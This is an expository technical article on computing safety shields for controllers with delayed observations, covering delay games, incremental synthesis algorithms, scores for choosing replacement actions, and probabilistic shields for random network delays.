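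Their proof translates the problem into "delay games", in which one player sees the other's moves in advance. The opening phase shows more directly why an exponential bound exists. Under a delay of δ, the controller's first δ actions must be safe without any readings. After each of these actions, the system may be in any of a set of states. A game with |S| states has at most 2^|S| such sets, so if δ is that large, some set must occur twice. The controller can then keep the system safe forever by repeating the actions between the two occurrences.

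So if a safety game can be won at every delay, it can be won without any readings, by following a fixed sequence of actions. The robot, for example, can win by continually backing off. In such games, readings are useful only because they let the shield permit other actions as well.

The translation into delay games also shows how hard it is to recognise the games that the controller can win however long the delay is. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it with memory polynomial in the size of the game, but computer scientists believe that the worst-case running time must grow faster than any polynomial. The problem is harder for other goals. If the controller has to reach a target instead of avoiding danger, it is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. For goals written in linear temporal logic, a common language for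 requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer", it is 3EXPTIME-complete, and the worst-case running time is a tower of three exponentials.

### The size of the reduced game

If the original game has |S| states and |Act| actions, the reduced game has |S| × |Act|^δ pairs, plus a few extra states for the opening phase. Solving an ordinary safety game takes time proportional to its size, so each extra step of delay multiplies the solving time by the number of actions.

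In the intersection model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, two cars each have 51 possible distances from the crossing and 21 possible speeds. That gives about 1.15 million states. With three actions and half-second steps, the reduced game grows as follows:

| δ | Delay | Pairs in the reduced game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1.15 million |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 3.4 million |
| 2 | 1 s | 10.3 million |
| 3 | 1.5 s | 31 million |
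| 5 | 2.5 s | 279 million |
| 10 | 5 s | 68 billion |

For short delays, this reduction is still far better than the general method for games with hidden information, which may have to consider every possible set of states. The intersection model has 2^|S| such sets, a number with about 345,000 digits. Delay is easier to handle because the agent always knows one earlier state and the δ actions that followed it.

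Any reduction makes some games grow exponentially with the delay. Chen and colleagues argue this by nesting copies of the junction game inside one another, so that the controller has to store more and more of its own actions to determine its position. The memory it needs grows exponentially with the delay, and the states of any equivalent game without delay have to include that memory.

The complexity of deciding whether a controller can win at a given delay is not fully known. Fränzle, Kröger, Winter and Zimmermann prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard when the delay δ is written in binary. The only upper bound they give is doubly exponential time, which comes from writing out the reduced game. The gap is so wide because a delay of a million steps takes only 20 binary digits to write down but requires a register with a million entries.

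These are worst cases. In practice, the delay is usually a few steps and many pairs are lost early. Chen and colleagues' practical algorithm therefore raises the delay one step at a time and discards the states that are already lost, instead of building the whole reduced game.

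## Computing the shield one delay step at a time

The algorithm of Chen and colleagues computes a table of permitted actions for each delay from 0 up to δ and uses each table to build the next. Cano Córdoba's thesis restates it in whole steps and adapts it to shields:

1. Solve the undelayed game to get ρ_0.
2. For each delay d from 1 to δ, build ρ_d by permitting only the actions that ρ_(d−1) permits after every possible next observation.
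3. In each new table, delete any action that can lead to an entry with no permitted actions. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
4. Find the blind opening moves that lead to entries with at least one permitted action.

If the start state has no safe opening at some delay d, the algorithm stops, because no shield exists for d or any longer delay.

### From one delay to the next

Suppose the newest observation s is d steps old and the register holds a₁…a_d. The next observation will be one of the states in T(s, a₁). If it had already arrived, the newest reading would be only d − 1 steps old, the register would hold a₂…a_d, and the previous table would list the permitted actions. Any state in T(s, a₁) is possible, so the shield permits only the actions that all of those lists share:

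ρ_d(s, a₁…a_d) = ⋂ ρ_(d−1)(s′, a₂…a_d), taken over all s′ in T(s, a₁)

For the robot and the obstacle, going from delay 0 to delay 1 gives this table:

| Observed gap | Permitted after forward | Permitted after hold | Permitted after back off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | back off |
| 2 | none | back off | hold, back off |
| 3 | back off | hold, back off | all three |
| 4 | hold, back off | all three | all three |
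| 5 or more | all three | all three | all three |

If the observed gap is 4 and a forward move follows, the gap is now 2 or 3. The undelayed shield permits "hold" and "back off" at 2 and all three actions at 3, so only "hold" and "back off" are allowed at both.

The entry for an observed gap of 1 followed by a forward move is empty because the robot has already collided. Play never reaches this entry, because the robot would have had to choose "forward" when the true gap was 1. The shield had only an older reading at that moment, but 1 was one of the gaps it had to allow for, and ρ_0 forbids "forward" at 1. The other two empty entries are unreachable for the same reason.

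The delay-2 table follows from the delay-1 table. In the earlier replay, the shield had a reading of 5 and a register of "hold, forward". The next observation would be 4 or 5. After a forward move, the delay-1 table permits "hold" and "back off" at 4 and every action at 5. The shield therefore permits "hold" and "back off", the actions allowed at both 4 and 5, as it did in the replay.

### Removing actions that lead to a dead end

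Taking the shared actions isn't enough, because the previous table was computed as if all later readings would arrive one step sooner than they will. An entry can therefore be empty even though every list that went into it contained an action.

This happens in the matching game behind a door at δ = 1. The entry for an agent that has just gone in is empty, although ρ_0 permits entering. The algorithm therefore goes back to the entry for an agent that has been waiting outside and deletes "enter", leaving only "wait".

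A deletion can empty another entry, and the algorithm then has to go back further. Chen and colleagues' junction game shows how far this can go. Call the two positions A and B. At the junction, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. Only a is harmless at A and only b at B, and after the harmless action the environment either returns play to the junction or moves it to the other position. The table for δ = 1 is:

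| Observed position | Permitted after a | Permitted after b |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | a | b |
| A | b | none |
| B | none | a |

Let δ = 2, and suppose the controller observed A and has since played a and b. After a, play was at the junction or at B. If it was at the junction, b led to A's counterpart B, where the next action must be b. If it was at B, the next action must be a. No action works in both cases, so the entry is empty.

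The controller can reach this situation by choosing b when it observes the junction and has already played a twice. Deleting b empties that entry too, because b was the only action permitted there. The same happens with a and b swapped, which leaves no entry with a permitted action. The game therefore has a shield for one step of delay but not for two.

The algorithm only has to start deleting from empty entries for which all the lists they were built from contained an action. If one of those lists was already empty, the move leading there was already missing from the previous table, as with the robot that goes forward at a gap of 1.

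Each table must also list every safe action. Suppose "hold" and "back off" are both safe after one possible next observation, but only "back off" is safe after another. If the algorithm had kept only "hold" for the first, the two lists would have no action in common, and it would wrongly conclude that the robot could not be kept safe. Chen and colleagues rely on this completeness to prove that their algorithm finds a winning strategy whenever one exists, and that the strategy is maximally permissive.

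### Opening moves

The algorithm finds the opening moves by first checking which full registers have a non-empty entry for the start state, then working backwards through shorter and shorter openings. If the environment can move first, the opening must work for every state that move can produce.

For a robot that starts at a gap of 2 with δ = 2, the three safe openings are "hold, back off", "back off, hold" and "back off, back off". The robot may start with either move but must back off after a hold.

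Read literally, the pseudocode of Chen and colleagues omits entries the shield needs, because it fills them in only for registers that are also safe at the start. For example, a robot that starts at a gap of 1 must first back off, but once the gap has grown it can safely go forward. The shield then needs entries for registers that would have been fatal at the start. Cano Córdoba's version avoids this problem by going through every register.

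### Why early losses save work

A state is lost at delay d if its entry is empty for every register. Extra delay never helps the controller, so a state lost at one delay is lost at all longer ones, and the algorithm can stop considering it. With nine actions, dropping a state lost at delay 1 avoids computing 81 entries at delay 2 and 729 at delay 3.

Individual empty entries also save some work. In the robot game, 3 of the 30 entries at delay 1 are empty, so the algorithm can mark 9 of the 90 entries at delay 2 as empty without checking the third action. The saving is small because the robot can always back off, so no gap has all its entries empty.

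The incremental algorithm does worst on games where few or no states become losing until the delay is long. Its tables then grow as fast as the reduced game, and Chen and colleagues give the same exponential worst-case bound for both methods. The incremental algorithm is faster only if some states become losing at short delays. Collision games often have such states, since a robot cornered by an obstacle usually can't be kept safe once the delay reaches a step or two.

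### Remembering fewer actions

In Cano Córdoba's limited-memory variant, the register holds only the latest μ actions, where μ is at most δ. Up to delay μ, the computation is the same. For each further step of delay, the register no longer contains the action taken right after the newest observation. The algorithm therefore collects every state that any action could lead to from s, looks up each one in the previous table with the same register, and again keeps only the actions common to all of them.

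Suppose δ = 2 and the robot has held still twice. If the register stores both actions, the robot may go forward at a reading of 5. If it stores only the latest action, the shield must account for the possibility that the earlier one was a forward move, so the robot needs a reading of 6.

The loss is greater at small gaps. At a reading of 1 or 2, the rule accounts for the possibility that an earlier forward move has already caused a collision, so it permits no action, even though a careful shield would never have allowed that move. Backing off at every low reading keeps this robot safe without a register. The limited-memory algorithm can therefore miss safe strategies that use no more memory than it does.

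The cost of computing the shield is of the order of

δ · |S| · |Env| · |Act|^μ

where |Env| is the largest number of moves the environment can choose from in any state. With μ fixed, the cost grows only in proportion to the delay. For the intersection model with its 1.15 million states, three actions per car and δ = 5, the formula gives:

| Actions stored (μ) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|
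| 5 | 4.2 billion |
| 2 | 155 million |
| 0 | 17 million |

The 2023 paper by Cano Córdoba and colleagues gives the worst case as |S|^δ, which raises the number of states, rather than the number of actions, to the power of the delay. For the intersection model at δ = 3, this is about 1.5 × 10^18, while the thesis formula with a full register gives 279 million. The larger figure does not predict the actual running time, because that many operations would take 48 years at a billion per second, and the team computed the shield in under three minutes.

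### How fast the algorithm is

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm mainly on their game in which a robot avoids a child, using rooms from 4 × 4 to 7 × 8 cells. The child moves one cell at a time. The robot can stay put or make one of eight two-part moves, such as up and then right. As a baseline, the researchers built the reduced game and solved it with the same program they used for delay 0. Both methods ran in Mathematica on a computer with 8 GB of memory and had a limit of one hour per problem.

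The times below are in seconds, and delays are converted to whole steps. The figures for δ = 2 come from runs at delay 3 in their count, which is as hard as delay 4.

| Room | States | Reduction, δ = 1 | Incremental, δ = 1 | Reduction, δ = 2 | Incremental, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 224 | 11.73 | 0.22 | 1,059 | 0.25 |
| 4 × 5 | 360 | 33.80 | 0.46 | 3,085 | 0.63 |
| 5 × 5 | 598 | 97.10 | 1.16 | over 1 hour | 1.71 |
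| 6 × 6 | 1,224 | 511 | 5.12 | over 1 hour | 10.30 |
| 7 × 7 | 2,350 | 2,183 | 19.04 | over 1 hour | 52.47 |
| 7 × 8 | 3,024 | over 1 hour | 32.69 | over 1 hour | 108.60 |

The incremental algorithm is much faster throughout, but two things make the gap look larger than it would be elsewhere.

Part of the incremental algorithm's advantage comes from how poorly the baseline solver scales. In the 4 × 4 room, one step of delay makes the game about nine times as large, but the solver took almost 150 times as long. If its running time had grown in proportion to the game's size, it would have needed about 0.7 seconds at δ = 1 and 6.5 seconds at δ = 2. The incremental algorithm would still have been faster, by a factor of about 3 at δ = 1 and 26 at δ = 2.

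The robot also can't guarantee its escape at δ = 2 in any of these rooms. The incremental algorithm can stop as soon as it finds that the start state is losing, which is why the last step of delay adds only 0.03 seconds in the 4 × 4 room. Chen and colleagues report that their method cut the number of states by about 99% in the room games, but they measured this at the shortest delay at which the robot loses. The saving may be smaller at the delays engineers care about, where a shield exists.

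They also compared the algorithm with SafetySynth, which won a track of an annual competition for such solvers from 2016 to 2018. SafetySynth is a symbolic solver, meaning that it stores whole sets of states as compact diagrams and updates them together instead of one by one. It can't handle delay itself, so they gave it the reduced game. For these runs they used a "stubborn" child that moves only left or down, which lets the robot cope with longer delays. In the 7 × 7 room, the times in seconds were:

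| δ | Reduction + SafetySynth | Incremental | Can the robot guarantee its escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.23 | 3.60 | yes |
| 1 | 2.48 | 10.08 | yes |
| 2 | 23.01 | 31.18 | yes |
| 3 | 2,224.62 | 32.98 | no |

SafetySynth was faster at every delay for which the robot could escape, but took 67 times as long as the incremental algorithm at the delay for which the robot couldn't. In the 6 × 6 room, the incremental algorithm was already faster at δ = 2, taking 7.5 seconds to SafetySynth's 19.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method is always faster at larger delays, even though it handles states one at a time. Their data support this for proving that no controller exists, but where one does exist, the two methods' times were within a factor of about four of each other in these two rooms.

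The tests also cover a narrow range of games. Chen and colleagues wanted to use the competition's standard problems, but the file formats made it impractical to add an action register. They couldn't include AbsSynthe, another leading solver, because it didn't support the way their games set the start state.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues later rewrote the algorithm in C++, which made it faster. They made only minor changes to the method and attribute almost all of the speedup to the new implementation.

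### When to stop raising the delay

If the controller can win a game at every delay, the algorithm never reaches a delay at which the controller loses. Chen and colleagues built a game with 14 states in which the controller could still win at 15 steps of delay, the longest they managed within an hour, compared with 11 steps for the direct reduction.

One conjecture gives a stopping point based on the game's cycles. This delay is the least common multiple of all cycle lengths, plus the lengths of the longest path from the start into a cycle and the longest path from a cycle to an unsafe state. A controller that can win at that delay should be able to win at any delay. For the 14-state game, checking up to a delay of 15 steps would be enough to determine whether a controller can win at every delay.

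*On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* proves an exponential bound, which is much less practical because it exceeds 16,000 steps for 14 states. An engineer who already knows the delay is at most δ can ignore this bound and stop at δ.

### DGame and newer solvers

Chen and colleagues released their program as DGame, and Chen (2021) published the code with worked examples in *Synthesizing Controllers for Safety Games under Delayed Information*. The user supplies a game graph, a start state, the unsafe states and a maximum delay. The delay is counted in single moves, so a delay of two steps is entered as 4. DGame returns either a winning strategy or the delay at which the controller starts to lose, together with the states it has found to be losing.

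The program can stop early, as its output for the 4 × 4 room shows. At the losing delay, it had listed entries for only seven positions and marked 45 of the 224 states as lost when it found that the start state was lost. It also groups moves that end in the same cell, such as "down, then left" and "left, then down", which shortens the list of registers. This grouping would help in any model where different actions have identical effects.

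DGame is a prototype from 2018, tested on Mathematica 10. Chen and colleagues wrote in both versions of their paper that they planned a symbolic successor, but none seems to have appeared.

*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) gives a more recent symbolic algorithm for games without delay, with goals that combine staying safe and eventually reaching a target. The algorithm alternates between the computations for these two parts rather than nesting one inside the other, so each round can build on the winning states already found. A plain safety game needs only one such computation, and the number of set operations is at most proportional to the number of states. An engineer could run a solver of this kind on the reduced game, as Chen and colleagues did with SafetySynth, but it would start afresh at each delay. Using symbolic sets with step-by-step pruning could combine the strengths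 of both methods, especially for large models in which a shield exists.

Real-time games are harder to solve even without delay. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* proves that deciding whether a controller can reach its goal is EXPTIME-hard even if at most one action is pending at a time. This hardness carries over from ordinary timed games, which the paper converts into delayed ones with little extra work.

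## Choosing the replacement action

A post-shield has to send exactly one action to the machine, so it needs a rule for picking a substitute when it blocks a proposal. Every action in ρ_δ is safe, so the rule can't weaken the guarantee, but it does affect how soon the shield has to step in again.

Suppose δ = 2, the obstacle has stood still for some time at a gap of 4, and the robot's policy always proposes "forward". Here the shield permits "forward" only at a gap of at least 5. If the rule substitutes "hold", the gap stays at 4 and the shield intervenes at every step. If the rule substitutes "back off", the gap grows to 5, the shield permits the next forward move, and the gap returns to 4, so the shield intervenes only at every other step. The robot gets no closer to its goal under either rule.

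The simplest rule is a fixed ranking. For cars at an intersection, Cano Córdoba's thesis ranks braking above coasting and coasting above accelerating. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a post-shield can force the agent into safe but poor behaviour in dangerous situations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this weakness by picking the allowed action for which the agent has learned to expect the most reward. To reduce future interventions, Cano Córdoba and colleagues give each state a score and choose the action that leads to the best score on average.

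### Two scores for a state

The controllability value of a state is the largest delay under which it can still be kept safe. In the tables from the previous section, this is the largest d for which ρ_d has a non-empty entry for that state with at least one register. A state outside the winning region gets −1.

Some states can be kept safe at any delay, so the computation needs a cutoff, written δ_max. A state that is still controllable at δ_max gets the value δ_max. Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the cutoff to 3 in their gridworld experiments.

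This method requires computing every table up to δ_max. A shield for delay δ already needs the tables up to δ, so only the tables for longer delays require extra computation. For the intersection model with a full register, raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 increases the work about fifteenfold.

Because the definition requires only one good register, a state can have a high controllability value even when the actions the agent has actually taken since that state leave it no safe choice at the longer delay.

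The score is also useless in some games. For example, the robot facing an obstacle can always back off, so every gap from 1 to 10 reaches the cutoff and the rule can't distinguish "hold" from "back off".

The robustness value is the number of steps the system would take to leave the winning region if the agent and the environment both made the worst possible moves. The gap can shrink by two cells per step, so the robot's robustness value is half the gap, rounded up. It is 1 at gaps of 1 and 2, and 5 at gaps of 9 and 10.

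A single breadth-first search backwards from the states outside the winning region finds all the robustness values. Its running time grows linearly with the number of states. The 2023 paper measures the distance to an unsafe state rather than to the edge of the winning region. That distance can be longer, because a system may become unable to avoid an unsafe state several steps before reaching it.

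### Averaging over what may have happened

With current readings, a shield could look up the score of each state that an action might lead to. Under delay, the state the action will start from is uncertain. The shield therefore adds each permitted action to the register in turn, computes the states the system may be in after that action takes effect, and averages their scores. The average has to be taken after the new action because the forward set before it is the same for every candidate.

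In the thesis, the average runs over sequences of events:

E(s, a₁…a_δ, a) = (1/n) · Σ φ(s′)

Here φ is either score, n is the number of possible sequences of events since the reading, and s′ is the state at the end of each sequence. A state that three sequences lead to counts three times. If the register stores fewer than δ actions, the sequences also cover every possible value of the missing actions.

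In the earlier replay with δ = 2, the shield had a reading of 5 and a register of "hold, forward". It had to block another "forward" and could substitute "hold" or "back off". By the time the substitute has taken effect, the obstacle will have had three chances to advance:

| Advances by the obstacle | Ways this can happen | Gap after "hold" | Robustness | Gap after "back off" | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
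| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The average is 12/8 = 1.5 for "hold" and 16/8 = 2 for "back off", so the robustness rule selects "back off", whereas the replay used "hold".

The average weights all sequences as equally likely. Cano Córdoba states this assumption and leaves more realistic probabilities to future work. The assumption fits poorly with the safety game, in which the environment is an opponent. If an obstacle always advanced, the outcome would always be the last row of the table, where the two actions score the same. A wrong assumption can lead to a poor choice but not an unsafe one, because the rule only chooses among actions that ρ_δ permits.

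Listing every sequence can cost more than computing the permitted actions. The bound in the thesis is of the order of

|S| · (|Env| · |Act|)^δ

plus the cost of the scores themselves. For the intersection model at δ = 5, this comes to 68 billion operations, about 16 times the cost of the tables. Storing fewer actions doesn't help, since each forgotten action adds as many sequences as it removes registers. An implementation can avoid most of this work by building the sums as the incremental algorithm builds its tables. The total for a register is the sum of the totals for the possible next observations, each with the oldest action removed. For the same model, this takes under 4 billion operations.

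### A grid with two unsafe cells

Cano Córdoba illustrates the two rules on a grid 7 cells wide and 9 high, with unsafe cells at (4, 4) and (6, 7). In each step, the robot moves one cell in any of the four directions or stays put. The environment, like a gust of wind, then pushes the robot one cell in any of the four directions or leaves it in place. A move off the grid has no effect.

Let δ = 1. The newest reading puts the robot at (3, 4), next to an unsafe cell, and it has since moved up. It would now be at (3, 5), but the environment may have pushed it to any neighbouring cell. An action is safe if it takes the robot to a cell at least two moves from both unsafe cells, so that one push can't cause a violation:

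| Possible current cell | Safe actions |
|---|---|
| (3, 5) | up, left, stay |
| (4, 5) | up, left, right |
| (3, 4) | up, left, down |
| (2, 5) | all five |
| (3, 6) | all five |

Only "up" and "left" appear in every row. The shield must therefore replace "right", "down" and "stay" with one of these two.

The environment has five choices in the unseen step and five more after the replacement, which makes 25 sequences. The robot and the environment can together cover two cells per step, so a cell's robustness value is half its distance to the nearest unsafe cell, rounded up. The sequences divide as follows:

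| Replacement | Ending at value 1 | Ending at value 2 | Ending at value 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 | 16 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Up | 10 | 14 | 1 | 1.64 |

The robustness rule should therefore choose "left". Moving up takes the robot away from (4, 4) but towards (6, 7).

The thesis instead gives an expected controllability of 74/26 for "left" and 73/26 for "up", and concludes that the controllability rule picks "left" while the robustness rule picks "up". Its sentence on robustness compares "up" with "right", but this must be a slip for "left", because the shield has already blocked "right".

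The example still doesn't work with the label corrected. There are 25 sequences, not 26, and the robustness averages favour "left". The controllability values should also be equal. From any cell the robot could reach in this example, it can stay safe without readings by always moving left, because a push to the right can only undo its last move. All these cells therefore reach the cutoff, whatever it is, so under the stated rules controllability doesn't favour either action.

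### How far the scores can diverge

Cano Córdoba and colleagues found in gridworld experiments that the two rules chose the same replacement in most states. They recommend robustness because it takes less computation than the other score and leads to almost the same number of interventions. In a thesis, Cano Córdoba examines whether one score guarantees anything about the other and finds only a weak link, which depends on μ, the number of actions the register stores.

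If a state is controllable at delay δ with μ stored actions, its robustness value is at least δ − μ + 1. Otherwise the δ − μ actions that are not stored could already have taken the agent out of the winning region, and the limited-memory algorithm would find no action to permit.

For the robot with δ = 2 and one stored action, the bound requires a robustness value of at least 2, which means a gap of at least 3. This is why the entries for readings of 1 and 2 were empty.

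Applied to the start state s₀, whose robustness value is φ_r(s₀), the bound gives a minimum memory:

μ ≥ δ − φ_r(s₀) + 1

The robustness value is 3 for a robot that starts at a gap of 6. A delay of 5 requires at least three stored actions, and each further step of delay requires one more. This bound applies to shields that the limited-memory algorithm computes. The thesis presents it as a limit on all strategies, which is too strong because the robot can stay safe without memory by always backing off.

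When the register is full, μ equals δ and the bound falls to 1, which means only that the state is in the winning region. Cano Córdoba proves that no useful bound exists in this case by constructing games in which one score is high and the other is low.

A state can have high robustness but low controllability. For example, the environment might place the system on one of two parallel tracks, where one of the agent's actions keeps the system on its track and the other switches tracks. After δ steps, the tracks reach two positions where the action that is safe on one is fatal on the other. The agent can count its own switches, but if its newest reading predates the environment's choice, it doesn't know which track it started on and so can't tell which action is safe. The state before that choice is therefore uncontrollable at delay δ, although a crash is at least δ + 1 steps away.

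The crash can be any number of steps further away. Cano Córdoba replaces each fatal exit with a new stage, in which the environment moves the system to one of several positions, each with a different fatal action. After any other action, the environment chooses again. An agent with current readings can survive indefinitely, but an agent whose readings are one step old can't. Each added stage makes the shortest route to a crash one step longer without making the start any more controllable.

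A simpler example is the matching game from earlier, placed at the end of a long corridor in which every action moves the agent forward. Lengthening the corridor can make the robustness value arbitrarily large, but the controllability value at the entrance is 0 because the agent can't avoid the game, which it loses with any delay.

In the opposite case, the environment never has a choice. An agent that remembers its actions can then calculate its exact current state, however old its reading, so every state in the winning region is controllable at every delay. The robustness value may still be 1. For example, a robot next to a pit on a perfectly still floor could fall in with one wrong move, even though delay doesn't make its situation any harder.

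A high controllability score doesn't ensure even a moderate robustness score, or vice versa. An engineer who needs a guaranteed minimum of controllability can build the shield for a larger delay δ, which keeps the system in states controllable at that delay. To guarantee a minimum of robustness, the engineer can treat a buffer zone at the edge of the winning region as unsafe. Either change leaves the agent fewer permitted actions.

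### What minimal interference guarantees

The earlier result that a shield built from ρ_δ interferes as little as possible uses Cano Córdoba's definition of interference. The interference set of a shield and an agent contains every situation in which the shield would interfere with that agent. A post-shield interferes when it changes an action the agent might propose, and a pre-shield interferes when it rules out an action the agent might have taken if unrestricted.

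A shield is minimally correct if it guarantees safety and, for every agent, interferes only in cases where every other correct shield with the same delay and memory also interferes. A minimally correct shield therefore never interferes with an agent that is already safe. Alshiekh and colleagues had earlier proved that shields with current observations interfere minimally, by showing that allowing any blocked action would create a non-zero chance of a later violation.

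Under delay, the only minimally correct pre-shield is the one that offers exactly the actions in ρ_δ. A post-shield is minimally correct if it passes every action in ρ_δ and replaces any other action with one from ρ_δ. Many post-shields meet this condition, and they differ only in which actions they substitute. The theorem assumes that a maximally permissive strategy exists for the given delay and memory. With a full register, one exists whenever the game can be won.

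The definition compares shields one situation at a time, so it doesn't limit the number of interventions over a run. The two rules at the start of this section both give minimally correct shields, but one intervenes twice as often because it keeps the robot where the next proposal is also unsafe. Choosing a high-scoring action is only a heuristic for avoiding this, because even a state far from danger may suit the agent's plans so poorly that the agent heads straight back toward danger.

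The definition also counts all interventions equally, whether the shield makes a car coast instead of accelerate or forces it to brake hard. The original framework of Bloem and colleagues is more flexible because the designer chooses how to measure the difference between the proposed and corrected outputs.

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes k-stabilizing shields, which may deviate from the controller's commands for at most k consecutive steps after an error. This limit can be impossible to guarantee, as the paper's example of a surveillance drone shows. The drone must leave a restricted zone within two time steps, but its planner commands it to stay. The shield sends it to another waypoint, while the planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still in the zone. The drone can't fly directly from its real position to the next waypoint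 in the plan, so the shield has to intervene again. The planned and actual positions can therefore differ indefinitely after a single error.

Humphrey and colleagues propose admissible shields, which guarantee recovery within a fixed number of steps where possible. Where recovery can't be guaranteed, the shields choose the correction that could end the deviation soonest if the planner's commands happen to help. This assumes that the planner doesn't work against the shield, which is reasonable for a human operator and a route planner. Their shields read current inputs, so using this method with delayed observations would also require the shield to work out when the real and planned positions matched again.

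## Shields for random delays with a target safety probability

A shield built for the longest possible delay is stricter than necessary whenever messages arrive sooner. Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023), in *Safe Networked Robotics via Formal Verification*, reduce this excess strictness by modeling the delay as random. Their shield must keep the robot safe with at least a probability p that the user chooses, such as 0.95, rather than rule out every accident. They later published the work as *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification*.

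### Making the delay part of the state

Narasimhan and colleagues call their model the Delayed Communication MDP. It extends an ordinary MDP of the robot and its surroundings, and each of its states has three parts:

- the newest observed state s
- the actions taken since s, padded with blanks to a length of δ
- the current delay d, the number of steps by which s lags

After the agent picks its next action, one of three things happens:

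1. No newer reading arrives. The delay rises to d + 1, s stays the same and the action joins the list.
2. The current state arrives. The delay falls to 0 and the list empties.
3. A newer reading arrives that is itself out of date. The new delay is between 1 and d, and the list keeps only the actions taken since that reading.

The delay can rise by only one step at a time, but it can fall by any amount. It cannot rise above δ, so the model still needs an upper bound on the delay.

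The probability of each outcome is a product of two factors. Write D(d′ | d) for the probability that a delay of d′ follows a delay of d. Then

Pr(next state) = D(d′ | d) · P(s′ | s, the oldest d − d′ + 1 actions)

where the second factor is the probability that those actions lead from the old reading s to the new one s′. If no reading arrives, no actions drop out of the list and this factor is 1.

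Take the robot and the obstacle again, with δ = 2, and suppose the obstacle advances with probability 1/2 in each step. The newest reading is one step old and showed a gap of 5. The robot has since gone forward and now holds. Suppose that from d = 1 the delay rises with probability 0.1, stays the same with probability 0.2 and falls to 0 with probability 0.7:

| New delay | Observed gap | Stored actions | Probability |
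|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | forward, hold | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | hold | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | hold | 0.1 |
| 0 | 4 | none | 0.175 |
| 0 | 3 | none | 0.35 |
| 0 | 2 | none | 0.175 |

The shield has all three parts of the state, so this is an ordinary MDP and standard software can solve it. The model ignores readings that arrive after a newer one, which loses no information if each reading shows the full state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) points out that ignoring them loses information when readings show only part of the state. For example, a late camera image could help work out a car's speed.

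### Estimating the delay probabilities

For their tests with real cars, Narasimhan and colleagues recorded Wi-Fi latency over several runs and sorted it into 100 ms bins, which gave three possible delays (0, 1 and 2). They used the recordings to estimate how likely each delay is to follow each of the others.

The labels suggest that delay 0 stands for latencies from 0 to 100 ms. If so, these bins round delays down, which is unsafe unless the robot model already allows for the lag.

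The model also needs the age of the newest available reading, which differs from the latency of individual messages. If one message arrives at once and the next takes two steps, the latency jumps from 0 to 2, but the age rises to 1 first. Probabilities taken directly from message latencies can therefore include jumps that the model doesn't allow.

A more serious assumption is that the next delay depends only on the current one. Suppose the delay rises from 1 to 2 in 2% of steps when the network is quiet and in 40% when it is congested. An estimate from pooled data falls between the two, so the shield is too strict in quiet periods and too lax in congested ones. The delay could also depend on the robot's position, since a robot that drives away from the router may lose signal just as it enters a narrow corridor.

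If the engineer knows only the upper bound on the delay, δ, Narasimhan and colleagues assume a constant delay of δ. They fill the initial list with an action that has no effect, which for their cars is a speed of zero.

### The shield and its threshold

Let V(x) be the highest probability of staying safe for ever that any strategy can reach from state x of the extended model. Let Q(x, a) be the same probability if the agent takes action a first:

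Q(x, a) = Σ Pr(x′ | x, a) · V(x′)

V(x) is the largest Q(x, a) over all actions, and it is 0 if x is unsafe. Value iteration finds these numbers by applying the two rules to every state until the values converge.

For a threshold ε between 0 and 1, the shield permits the following actions:

- If V(x) ≥ ε, it permits every action with Q(x, a) ≥ ε.
- If V(x) < ε, it permits only the actions with the highest Q(x, a).

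The second rule ensures that the agent always has a permitted action. When ε = 1 and safety can be guaranteed, the delay probabilities don't affect which actions the shield permits, because an action has a value of 1 only if it is safe under every possible delay pattern. With a constant delay, the permitted actions are then exactly those in ρ_δ. The probabilities matter when the user accepts some risk by setting ε below 1.

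Setting ε to the target p is not enough. Cano Córdoba gives an example in which a threshold of this kind guarantees almost nothing. An agent has two actions, a and b. Action b ends the task, with a 1% chance of an accident. Action a has a 5% chance of an accident and otherwise returns the agent to where it was. The agent can still switch to b after using a once, so the value of a is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, which is 95% of the best possible value, 0.99.

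Cano Córdoba's shield compares each action with the best available one, so with a threshold of 0.95 it permits a. It also permits a the next time, and every time after that:

| Probability of choosing a each time | Overall probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 83% |
| 1 | 100% |

Each decision passes the test because the test assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on. An absolute threshold of 0.94 fails in the same way. Cano Córdoba shows that for any per-step threshold below 1, the overall probability of staying safe can be arbitrarily low.

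### Searching for a threshold that meets the target

Narasimhan and colleagues therefore treat ε as a setting to tune:

1. Compute Q for every state and action.
2. Start with ε = 0, which permits everything.
3. Compute the probability that the controller stays safe behind this shield.
4. If the average over the start states is at least p, stop. Otherwise raise ε by a small fixed amount and return to step 3.

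They prove that the search succeeds whenever p is attainable, meaning p is at most the average of V over the start states. Raising ε only removes actions, so the worst result any controller could get behind the shield never gets worse. At ε = 1, only the highest-value actions remain, and an agent restricted to these is as safe as possible.

The whole theorem depends on the last step, which we check here. Taking a highest-value action leaves the expected value of V unchanged. Since V is never more than 1 and is 0 after an accident, the probability of still being safe after any number of steps is at least V(x). Any sequence of highest-value actions therefore gives this guarantee.

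In Cano Córdoba's example, a controller that always proposes action a has no chance of staying safe until ε exceeds 0.9405. If ε rises in steps of 0.01, the search stops at 0.95, where only action b remains, whether the target safety probability is 0.95 or 0.5.

The guarantee is an average over start states. If the safety probability is 0.99 from half of them and 0.91 from the other half, the shield meets a target of 0.95, but a robot that always starts in the worse half has a safety probability of only 0.91.

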